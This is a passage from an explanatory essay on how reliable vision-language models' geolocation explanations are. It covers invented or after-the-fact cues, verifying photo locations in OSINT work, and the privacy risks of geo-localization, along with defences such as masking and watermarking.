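| How often explanations contain an invented cue | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejected answers that are wrong |
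|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for right answers, 30% for wrong ones | 240 | 60 | 20% |
| 10% for right answers, 60% for wrong ones | 80 | 120 | 60% |

In the first case, the reader does no better than someone who rejects 300 answers at random, because finding a false cue doesn't help the reader tell whether the location is wrong.

An explanation whose cues all fit the answer can be very persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Three cues pointing to Italy are impressive if they could have pointed elsewhere, but a model that writes its cues to fit its answer will produce the same agreement for a wrong country. Readers therefore need a check that could count against the answer. For example, Radu Casapu, one of the GeoRC experts, placed a road in Spain rather than Portugal because its signposts were flat and wide. Anyone can look up Portuguese signposts and might find that he was wrong.

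Comparing the photograph with the place itself is better still, because it doesn't require trusting anyone's account. *GeoRC* notes that Frederick Cook offered a summit photograph as proof that he had climbed Denali in 1906, and that the picture was later traced to a different mountain.

Investigators need this kind of evidence whether or not they use a model. *OSINT Research Studios* (2024), which concerns investigations based on public information, says that they must verify whatever they collect, including by checking whether it has appeared before in another context. They can use a model's stated cues to decide where to look. Asking a VLM to confirm the place is a poor substitute for checking, since Zhang and Wang found that VLMs often accept false claims about nearby locations. A reverse image search may be nearly as good a starting point as a model. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots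 and Geolocation* (2025), the investigative group Bellingcat tested 20 language models, now old, on 25 travel photographs, and only a few ChatGPT models beat Google Lens, by a small margin.

The best testimony that stated reasons help people learn concerns reasons they write themselves. Casapu says that writing his down made his practice more methodical, and he calls it "a great training tool". A beginner who reads a VLM's reasons can pick up its mistakes. From Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of the Czech bollard, they would wrongly learn that the design is German. An invented cue could do less harm. If a model cites a nonexistent yellow town sign in Germany, the reader still learns what German town signs look like.

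### Hiding a location and confirming one

The cues that help a journalist verify a photograph can also help a stranger find the person who posted it. *GeoRC* acknowledges that better geo-localization threatens privacy, but adds that explanations would let people obscure the details that reveal a location.

Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to identify those details. They tested VLMs on 300 street-level panoramas from large cities, and Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 49% of them within 1 km. They used another model to sort the cues in Gemini's reasoning into 16 types. Gemini's average error was smallest when its reasoning included stations, bus stops or airports, and next smallest when it included language or text. Zhang and Cheng suggest masking revealing features before posting a photograph, or not posting it.

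Their averages don't show that masking a station would protect anyone, because a photograph of a station usually contains other cues. In the GeoCloak experiments, removing the top-ranked cue lowered o3's city-level accuracy only modestly. *GEO-Detective* (2025) tested four defences against a geo-localization agent and found that watermarking was the most effective and the other three gave limited protection.

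The person who posts a photograph also needs more from an explanation than the stranger does. Suppose someone posts a view from their balcony, and a VLM names the street and cites a pharmacy sign. The stranger can confirm the address by finding the pharmacy on Street View, even if the sign had no influence on the model's answer, so the stranger only needs the cue to be grounded and discriminative. The person who posted the photograph also needs the cue to be faithful and the list of cues to be complete. If the model actually recognised the row of roofs behind the pharmacy, blurring the sign does not make the home harder to find. They can check this by blurring the sign and running the model again, though a different model might still recognise the street from something else.
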